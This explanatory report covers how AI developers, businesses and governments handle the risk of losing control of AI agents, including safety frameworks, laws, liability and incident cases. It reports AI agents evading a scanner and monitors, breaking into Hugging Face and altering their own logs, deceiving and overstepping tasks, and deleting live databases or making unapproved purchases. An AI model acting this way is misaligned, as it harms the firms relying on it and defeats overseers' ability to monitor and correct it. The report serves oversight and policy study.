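2. Models reach the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.
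3. To test for a doubling, Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
4. The safeguards include logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate and whether work continues.

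If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain, because two years of ninefold gains would happen in one.

Deciding whether AI has crossed such a threshold takes judgment. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that its earlier threshold for automated research had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgments than it would like. It has changed the definition three times since. Under the July wording, AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady. This is a fair change, since steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Even so, Anthropic keeps redefining a threshold that is supposed to restrain it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended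 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has seen in current ones.

### What the companies promise about loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same definition of loss of control as the European code and sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model does long tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

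Tier 3 is difficult to test for, because an absence of recorded incidents could also mean that the model has become capable enough to evade the monitors. The developer therefore has to detect the problem at Tier 2, by instructing models to evade the monitors and measuring how often they succeed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has firmer consequences but a narrower scope. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI put the risks of a model hiding its abilities, evading safeguards or preventing shutdown into separate "research" categories.

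Google has moved in the same direction in stages. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That version called its warning levels for misalignment illustrative and gave no explicit criteria for how much risk to accept. In April 2026, the company combined misalignment and automated AI research into one category. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on Google's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

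Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. Its 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control.

Anthropic gives the most concrete account of how a loss of control might begin. It is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to act deceptively. Such systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with evidence about their safety.

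The companies have become less willing to promise to stop. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of ability. In February 2026 it replaced this with a list of things it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it cannot yet match them. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, saying it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

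The argument makes sense for one company, but if every company accepts it, none of them stops. As a check, Anthropic now requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to approve any decision that rests heavily on comparisons with rivals. Everyone making that decision would still be part of Anthropic's own governance.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The simplest way for them to show compliance is to sign and follow a voluntary code of practice. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January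 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Models on the EU market, normally those whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of about the same size as in California |
| Developer must assess | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, including from a model that evades control | Much the same risks as in California |
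| Developer must report | A safety report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Developer must publish | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to limit the risk | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework, and a report with each new model |
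| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine would hardly influence such a company's decision about a major release, but the publicity might, because investors and customers would learn that the company had broken its own safety rules.

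California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. This gives the promises some force, but it also encourages companies to make them vague, since a company that commits to less has less to violate. The law does not forbid any release. The European code goes further, because companies that sign it agree to continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they largely set the criteria themselves.

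The definitions of an incident also leave gaps. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If it doesn't, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so lawyers could argue over whether a similar attack met each of these conditions.

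### Models that stay inside the company

Most safety rules take effect when a model reaches customers. That timing works for medicines and cars, which do little harm before they leave the factory. But a developer can use an AI model as soon as it exists, and usually puts it to work on the company's own code and research, where it may have wider permissions than any customer would give it.

The AI Act's duties depend on whether a company places a model on the market. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The code covers the development of models that a company plans to put on the market, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack.

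California's law comes closer to filling this gap. It requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI's governance framework accordingly covers internal models "in some cases". Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and includes an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

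OpenAI has stopped work on internal models several times this year. In one case, it found that a new model had worked around a scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable. The model wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown after the July attack. The company paused reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also concerned that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, and the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the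 work being monitored.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

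This is the best evidence so far that tests of a model's tendencies can stop a commercial release. The decision went beyond the written thresholds, because the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track deception or overstepping a task. The people who made it deserve credit, but the next decision could go the other way without breaking the framework. A model can also keep running inside the company after its release is shelved. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships models to users.

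Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

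Anthropic is right about this. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it and from the mistakes it would make when customers used it. It gives much less protection against a misaligned model, which could do some of its worst damage inside the company that built it. Many of the legal duties in the table also don't apply to an unreleased model, and no outside users can notice its faults.

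OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind aviation and nuclear engineers write, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. 日本時事新聞's news report on that document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes training without internet access and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

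Someone still has to give that order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the monitors detect an attack, these rules would, on paper, end it about an hour later, compared with the eight days OpenAI took to discover the July attack.

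### Who checks the companies?

Outsiders mostly see what the companies agree to show them. METR had more independence in producing its *Frontier Risk Report* than under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit reports for a company's approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the public report and received a draft only a week before publication. METR also assessed the companies at a set time, whether or not they were releasing anything, which is useful because companies can use models internally without releasing them.

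The companies could still withdraw without the public learning that they had taken part. They could also remove confidential details, and METR flagged missing material only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected how hard it pushed back. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a government or customer cannot use the report to find the least careful developer.

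After the July attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have the developer train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

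METR's own investigators had much less access than this at OpenAI, so the public has only the company's account of the cause. Without access to the research model, outsiders cannot change one detail of the situation and see whether the agents still attack. They also cannot test whether OpenAI's fix deals with the cause or only with this version of the problem.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review if a Risk Report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But company officers, the board or the trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require review. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object.

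Employees are an important check because they know things outsiders don't, but they depend on the company for their jobs. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

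The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. In either case, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR.

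It can be hard to establish even how a company organises its safety work. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Agreeing on a pace

Because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind, the companies have begun to propose slowing down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. According to Veiga, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He also outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with responsible people's commands and values. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI,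 part II*, published in October, called for developers to act together and for governments to support them by changing the incentives and helping with monitoring.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grew. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

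OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn, and the words that actually appear are ones it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

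Perplexity is easy to measure, and companies can compare their figures if they all use the same text. It is also somewhat relevant to monitoring, because OpenAI's November study found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reward-based training. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer close to the limit would have a reason to spend more on it.

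Kaplan's last objection is especially awkward for OpenAI, because the same November study found that reward-based training can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, which would help if those tests measured what agents can do over long tasks and how often they evade a monitor. Someone would also have to verify each company's figures, including those for unreleased models, and an agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

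## What are the businesses that use AI expected to do?

Most of what regulators, courts and insurers ask of a business that buys an AI agent concerns which systems the agent can reach, how much it can spend and who watches it.

### Failures in ordinary firms

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database in about nine seconds in April 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the real reservations, and deleting it also removed the backups stored with them.

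The agent had used a digital key that PocketOS created for routine work on its web domains. Founder Jeremy Crane says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company would never have stored the key if it had known the key could also delete live data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), customers who deleted something through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. PocketOS was disrupted for 30 hours, and Railway eventually restored the data from separate disaster backups. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

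An accounting agent at a large financial company ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the case from a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. The agent was looking for discrepancies in the ledger when it came across a corrupted blank value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record without asking anyone, made more than 15,000 paid requests and disrupted live transactions. At about $3.30 a request, an automatic cut-off at $500 would have stopped it after roughly 150 requests, probably within a minute.

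In 2022 a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the discount, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

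None of these cases involved an attacker, and none of the systems resisted when someone intervened. The systems were unreliable in ordinary ways, and their errors were damaging because of the access or authority the firm had given them.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how likely any one firm is to be harmed by AI. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which gives 233 recorded AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press coverage. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (AI Incident Database, 2026), reproduces a news article and would probably not exist if Crane had kept quiet. The count also rises when more firms use AI or more journalists write about it, and it covers all kinds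 of harm from AI, so it is a poor measure of the risk to any one firm.

Surveys include firms that never made the news, but vendors fund many of them. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reports on a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned the survey from the Harris Poll. In the UK, 53% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

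"Rogue" here means breaking company policy, which could be anything from emailing the wrong customer to deleting a database. The article doesn't give the number of British respondents, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that an earlier Dataiku survey had only 75, all from large organisations. With a sample that small, chance alone could move the 53% by about 11 points in either direction. The poll's less dramatic findings may be more useful to a manager, since they concern what firms can do about an agent. Only 49% of the British officers could produce a record explaining what an agent had done, and 68% said they would need more than a day to detect a malicious agent.

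Other surveys show how much the answer depends on the question. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) counts firms where an agent acted beyond its intended scope. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a finding by ServiceNow, a business software company, that covers the past year. A press release carried by AAP (2026) puts the share of organisations with a "disruptive agent-related incident" at 98%, in a study that the data security company Rubrik supported. Figures that range from 31% to 98% can't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that a firm using agents should plan for a failure.

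### Context, affordances and permissions

To plan for one, Stix and colleagues ask an organisation to look at three things.

The **deployment context** is the task an AI system does and where it does it. An army might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread through connected systems before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

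**Affordances** are the means a system is given to act, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code. For each one, the organisation asks whether the task needs it and lists everything it would make possible, including things nobody intends. For instance, access to a cloud account could let an agent give itself more computing power.

**Permissions** are what the system is authorised to do with those means. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no permission to publish any. The guiding rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to grant only the permissions the task requires.

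A limit on what an AI agent may do only helps if something other than the model enforces it. Stix and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. A shop account with no payment card attached would have prevented the purchase when the user's instruction and the training did not. PocketOS likewise meant its agent to work only on the test copy of its system, but the agent could reach a key that also gave access to the real one.

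Stix and colleagues designed the framework for disasters far larger than these, and they admit it has limits. Besides the competitive pressure to widen permissions, a much more capable system might persuade people to give it more access, or get around the barriers. These risks from more capable systems are no reason for an ordinary firm to skip the exercise today, and Stix and colleagues recommend repeating it at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

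### A purchasing agent, step by step

Suppose the kitchen wholesaler from earlier sections applies this to its purchasing agent. The context is fairly safe, because running out of kettles wouldn't be an emergency. But the agent's orders feed into the accounts, the warehouse and the delivery dates that customers see, so one wrong stock figure could affect all three.

The agent needs to read stock levels and past orders, write to suppliers and place orders. It doesn't need payroll, customers' card details or the power to delete anything. It should have its own account instead of borrowing a buyer's login. The records will then show which actions were the agent's, and the firm can cut off the agent without locking out the buyer.

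| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read stock levels and past orders | Allowed |
| Order from an approved supplier, up to $2,000 | Allowed, up to a total of $10,000 a day |
| Place a larger order, or agree to a contract longer than three months | A buyer approves it first |
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details | The agent may only propose it, and finance staff phone the supplier to check |
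| Delete records, create accounts or change its own limits | No access |

A daily spending limit matters more than a limit on each order. An agent limited only to $2,000 per order could place 100 orders of $1,900 in one morning and commit the firm to $190,000. With a daily limit of $10,000, the firm can lose at most $10,000 for each day before someone notices, or $30,000 if nobody checks between Friday morning and Monday morning. A firm that could not bear that loss should lower the limit at weekends or have someone on call. The daily limit also has to count commitments as well as payments, because a three-year contract may cost nothing on the day the agent agrees to it.

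Approvals work only if there are few of them. A buyer who spends ten minutes on each order can check 5% of 200 daily orders in 100 minutes, but would need more than 33 hours to check them all.

The log should record what the agent read, which instructions it had, what it did, who approved the action and what that person saw on screen. The firm should store it where the agent can't write, since OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records during the July attack. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payments system that keeps similar records of what each party to a purchase was shown. Such records help establish what happened, but they don't determine who pays for a purchase that nobody approved.

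To stop the agent, someone has to cancel its login, halt its scheduled jobs, hold its unsent messages and list the orders already sent to suppliers. The wholesaler should name a person on every shift who may do this without asking permission, and should rehearse the shutdown.

The firm then has to keep trading without its AI purchasing agent. It needs a buyer who still knows the suppliers, a recent copy of the stock list that the agent's login can't access, and a simple way to place urgent orders by hand. Running purchasing without the agent for one day every few months would show whether these work. Work would be slower that day, but that is better than finding out during an emergency that nobody remembers how to order stock.

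Many firms do not yet meet these expectations. About 80% of the organisations Deloitte surveyed lacked mature controls for AI agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need a person's approval, live monitoring and a record of actions. Deloitte sells advice on these controls, but its finding is consistent with the Dataiku figures.

### What a reviewer needs

Many firms respond to worries about AI by saying that a person checks the output. Vincze, a lawyer who runs a company selling AI governance services, calls this check "accountability theater" if the person lacks the time, training or authority to challenge the AI.

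If the buyer doesn't have enough time, she approves orders she hasn't read, and automation bias makes this worse. Without training, she reads the order but can't tell that $38 is a strange price for that kettle, or that the agent has a known weakness with units and pack sizes. Her authority to reject orders is easier to overlook. If the wholesaler judges her by how few orders arrive late, and every rejection delays an order, she will learn to approve doubtful ones. She will also learn to approve them if she can flag an order but only her manager can block it, and he is in meetings until four.

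A reviewer who has no real chance of preventing a failure can be worse than none, because everyone else is less careful. She may also take the blame when the failure happens. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The wholesaler can test its oversight by slipping 20 faulty orders into the buyer's queue over a month, with a safeguard to stop them going out, and counting how many she catches. If she catches 12, the firm has a rough idea of how many errors her review misses and can cut her workload, improve her training or show her better information. A long record of approvals without a rejection is weak evidence that the review works, because the agent may be faultless or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

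### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns much of this into law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

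Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. A firm that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk
- report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
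- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for developers of general-purpose models. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Firms have longer to prepare than the original Act gave them. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that firms will follow. It also means that applicants rejected by a hiring system before December 2027 will not have the protection of Article 26.

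The wholesaler's purchasing agent is not high-risk under the Act, so these duties would not apply to it even in 2028. If the firm also had the agent rank job applicants, it would be putting a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. It could then become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system under Article 25, with the much heavier duties of a supplier. A manager could bring this about by typing a new instruction, so businesses have good reason to keep a list of what each agent does and who is responsible for it. Vincze recommends both, and ICAEW, the accountants' institute, warns that the risk is greater where nobody is responsible for the agents.

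### Guidance on agents

The most direct official advice on agents comes from security agencies. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guide addresses organisations that deploy and operate agents as well as those that build them (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026).

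The core advice in the Five Eyes agencies' joint guidance is that organisations should never give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". They should also put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains, according to a passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

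Few firms that have already bought agents will follow this guidance to the letter, because the valuable tasks are often the sensitive ones. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* says the guide is aimed at high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, but that others are likely to adopt it. A wholesaler could reasonably judge whether a task is "low-risk" after setting limits on the agent. Purchasing is less risky when the agent can spend only $10,000 a day and cannot add suppliers than when it can use the company's full credit line.

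Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's media and technology authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary but more encouraging about using agents. It asks organisations to do four things: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers before starting, make named people accountable and decide where their approval is needed, apply technical controls from testing through to live use, and give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly. It calls for human approval at particular checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, which is consistent with the calculation about the wholesaler's approvals.

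The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards that would let agents work securely with other systems. The same month, it consulted on how organisations should identify agents, decide what each may do and trace its actions back to a responsible person. PocketOS's case shows why this matters, since its trouble began with a key that worked in more places than its owner knew. NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework*, from 2023, already tells organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks, measure them and plan for switching systems off.

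### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

A firm is generally responsible for what its AI tells customers. In the case about the bereavement fare, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. This was a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, though another judge could easily adopt its reasoning.

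Contracts made by an AI agent usually bind the firm that uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The leading case on automated mistakes is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had cancelled trades that automated systems made at about 250 times the market price. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether one side had taken unfair advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading program, because the program did only what he had written. That test is hard to apply to an AI model, whose behaviour nobody wrote. A wholesaler whose agent orders 1,000 kettles instead of 100 should assume it will have to pay for them or negotiate, unless the supplier knew the order was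 an error.

Recovering the money from the agent's supplier is harder. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over some period and exclude lost profits. If the wholesaler pays $2,000 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover at most $24,000 of a $200,000 loss, and only if it can show that the supplier broke the contract.

People who have no contract with a firm can sue it for negligence if its carelessness injures them. They have to show that the firm did not take reasonable care. This gives voluntary guidance some legal force, because a court deciding what a careful firm would have done can look at what six national security agencies advised firms to do.

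The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to claim for its database.

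Insurance may not cover such losses either. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for some of its professional and directors' liability policies. Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. A firm that relies on its cyber insurance should check whether the policy pays only after an attack or a breach, because the $50,000 cloud bill involved neither.

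### Users or developers?

Everyone involved in the PocketOS case could have prevented it, so people disagreed about whom to blame. Crane blamed Cursor, its Claude model and Railway, while many people online said it was entirely his own fault (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). A photographer in Greece whose files an agent deleted was more willing to share the blame. He told reporters that he had trusted the agent too much, according to ICAEW.

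The argument for making users pay for losses is that they choose the AI's task and give it access to their systems. A developer can't see, for example, that a customer keeps its only recent backups in the same place as its live data. If developers had to cover every loss, careless customers would have little reason to improve, and prices would rise for everyone, including careful customers.

Developers and other suppliers, however, know far more than their customers about how their systems fail, and one repair protects every customer. Railway added its 48-hour delay within days, while thousands of customers working separately might never have thought of the problem. Small firms also can't inspect the model or negotiate the contracts that limit a supplier's liability. If users bear all the losses, suppliers lose money only when customers leave.

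Lawmakers have not settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but it leaves the courts to divide the loss among them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software screened applicants, and not only against the employers that used it. In 2025, by contrast, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault.

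A sensible starting point is to put the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a principle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in general. That is usually the supplier when every customer shares the fault, and the customer when the harm came from access it chose to grant, provided that the supplier made clear what the access allowed. Railway should therefore answer for a key whose powers its customer did not understand and for a deletion that took effect at once, while PocketOS should answer for having no separate backup less than three months old.

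## What are governments expected to do?

A firm can limit its own agents, but only a government can require every developer to report incidents, order one of them to stop, or negotiate with another country. Few governments have powers designed for an AI system that people can't control, and governments disagree about whether they need such powers.

### Detecting a loss of control

Governments learn about dangerous models mainly from developers' reports and from public testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes test models largely by agreement with the companies. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They suggest that governments consider making companies report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns,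 and track computing power.

Tests before release can't show how a system will behave once an organisation relies on it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, when given a routine bug to fix, the agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

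Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how to spot such behaviour from outside a company. They recommend three methods to start with:

- Collect conversations with AI systems that users post online, and look for deception or disobedience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Search public records of internet addresses and security certificates for signs that a system is copying itself or making unexpected connections.
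- Compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

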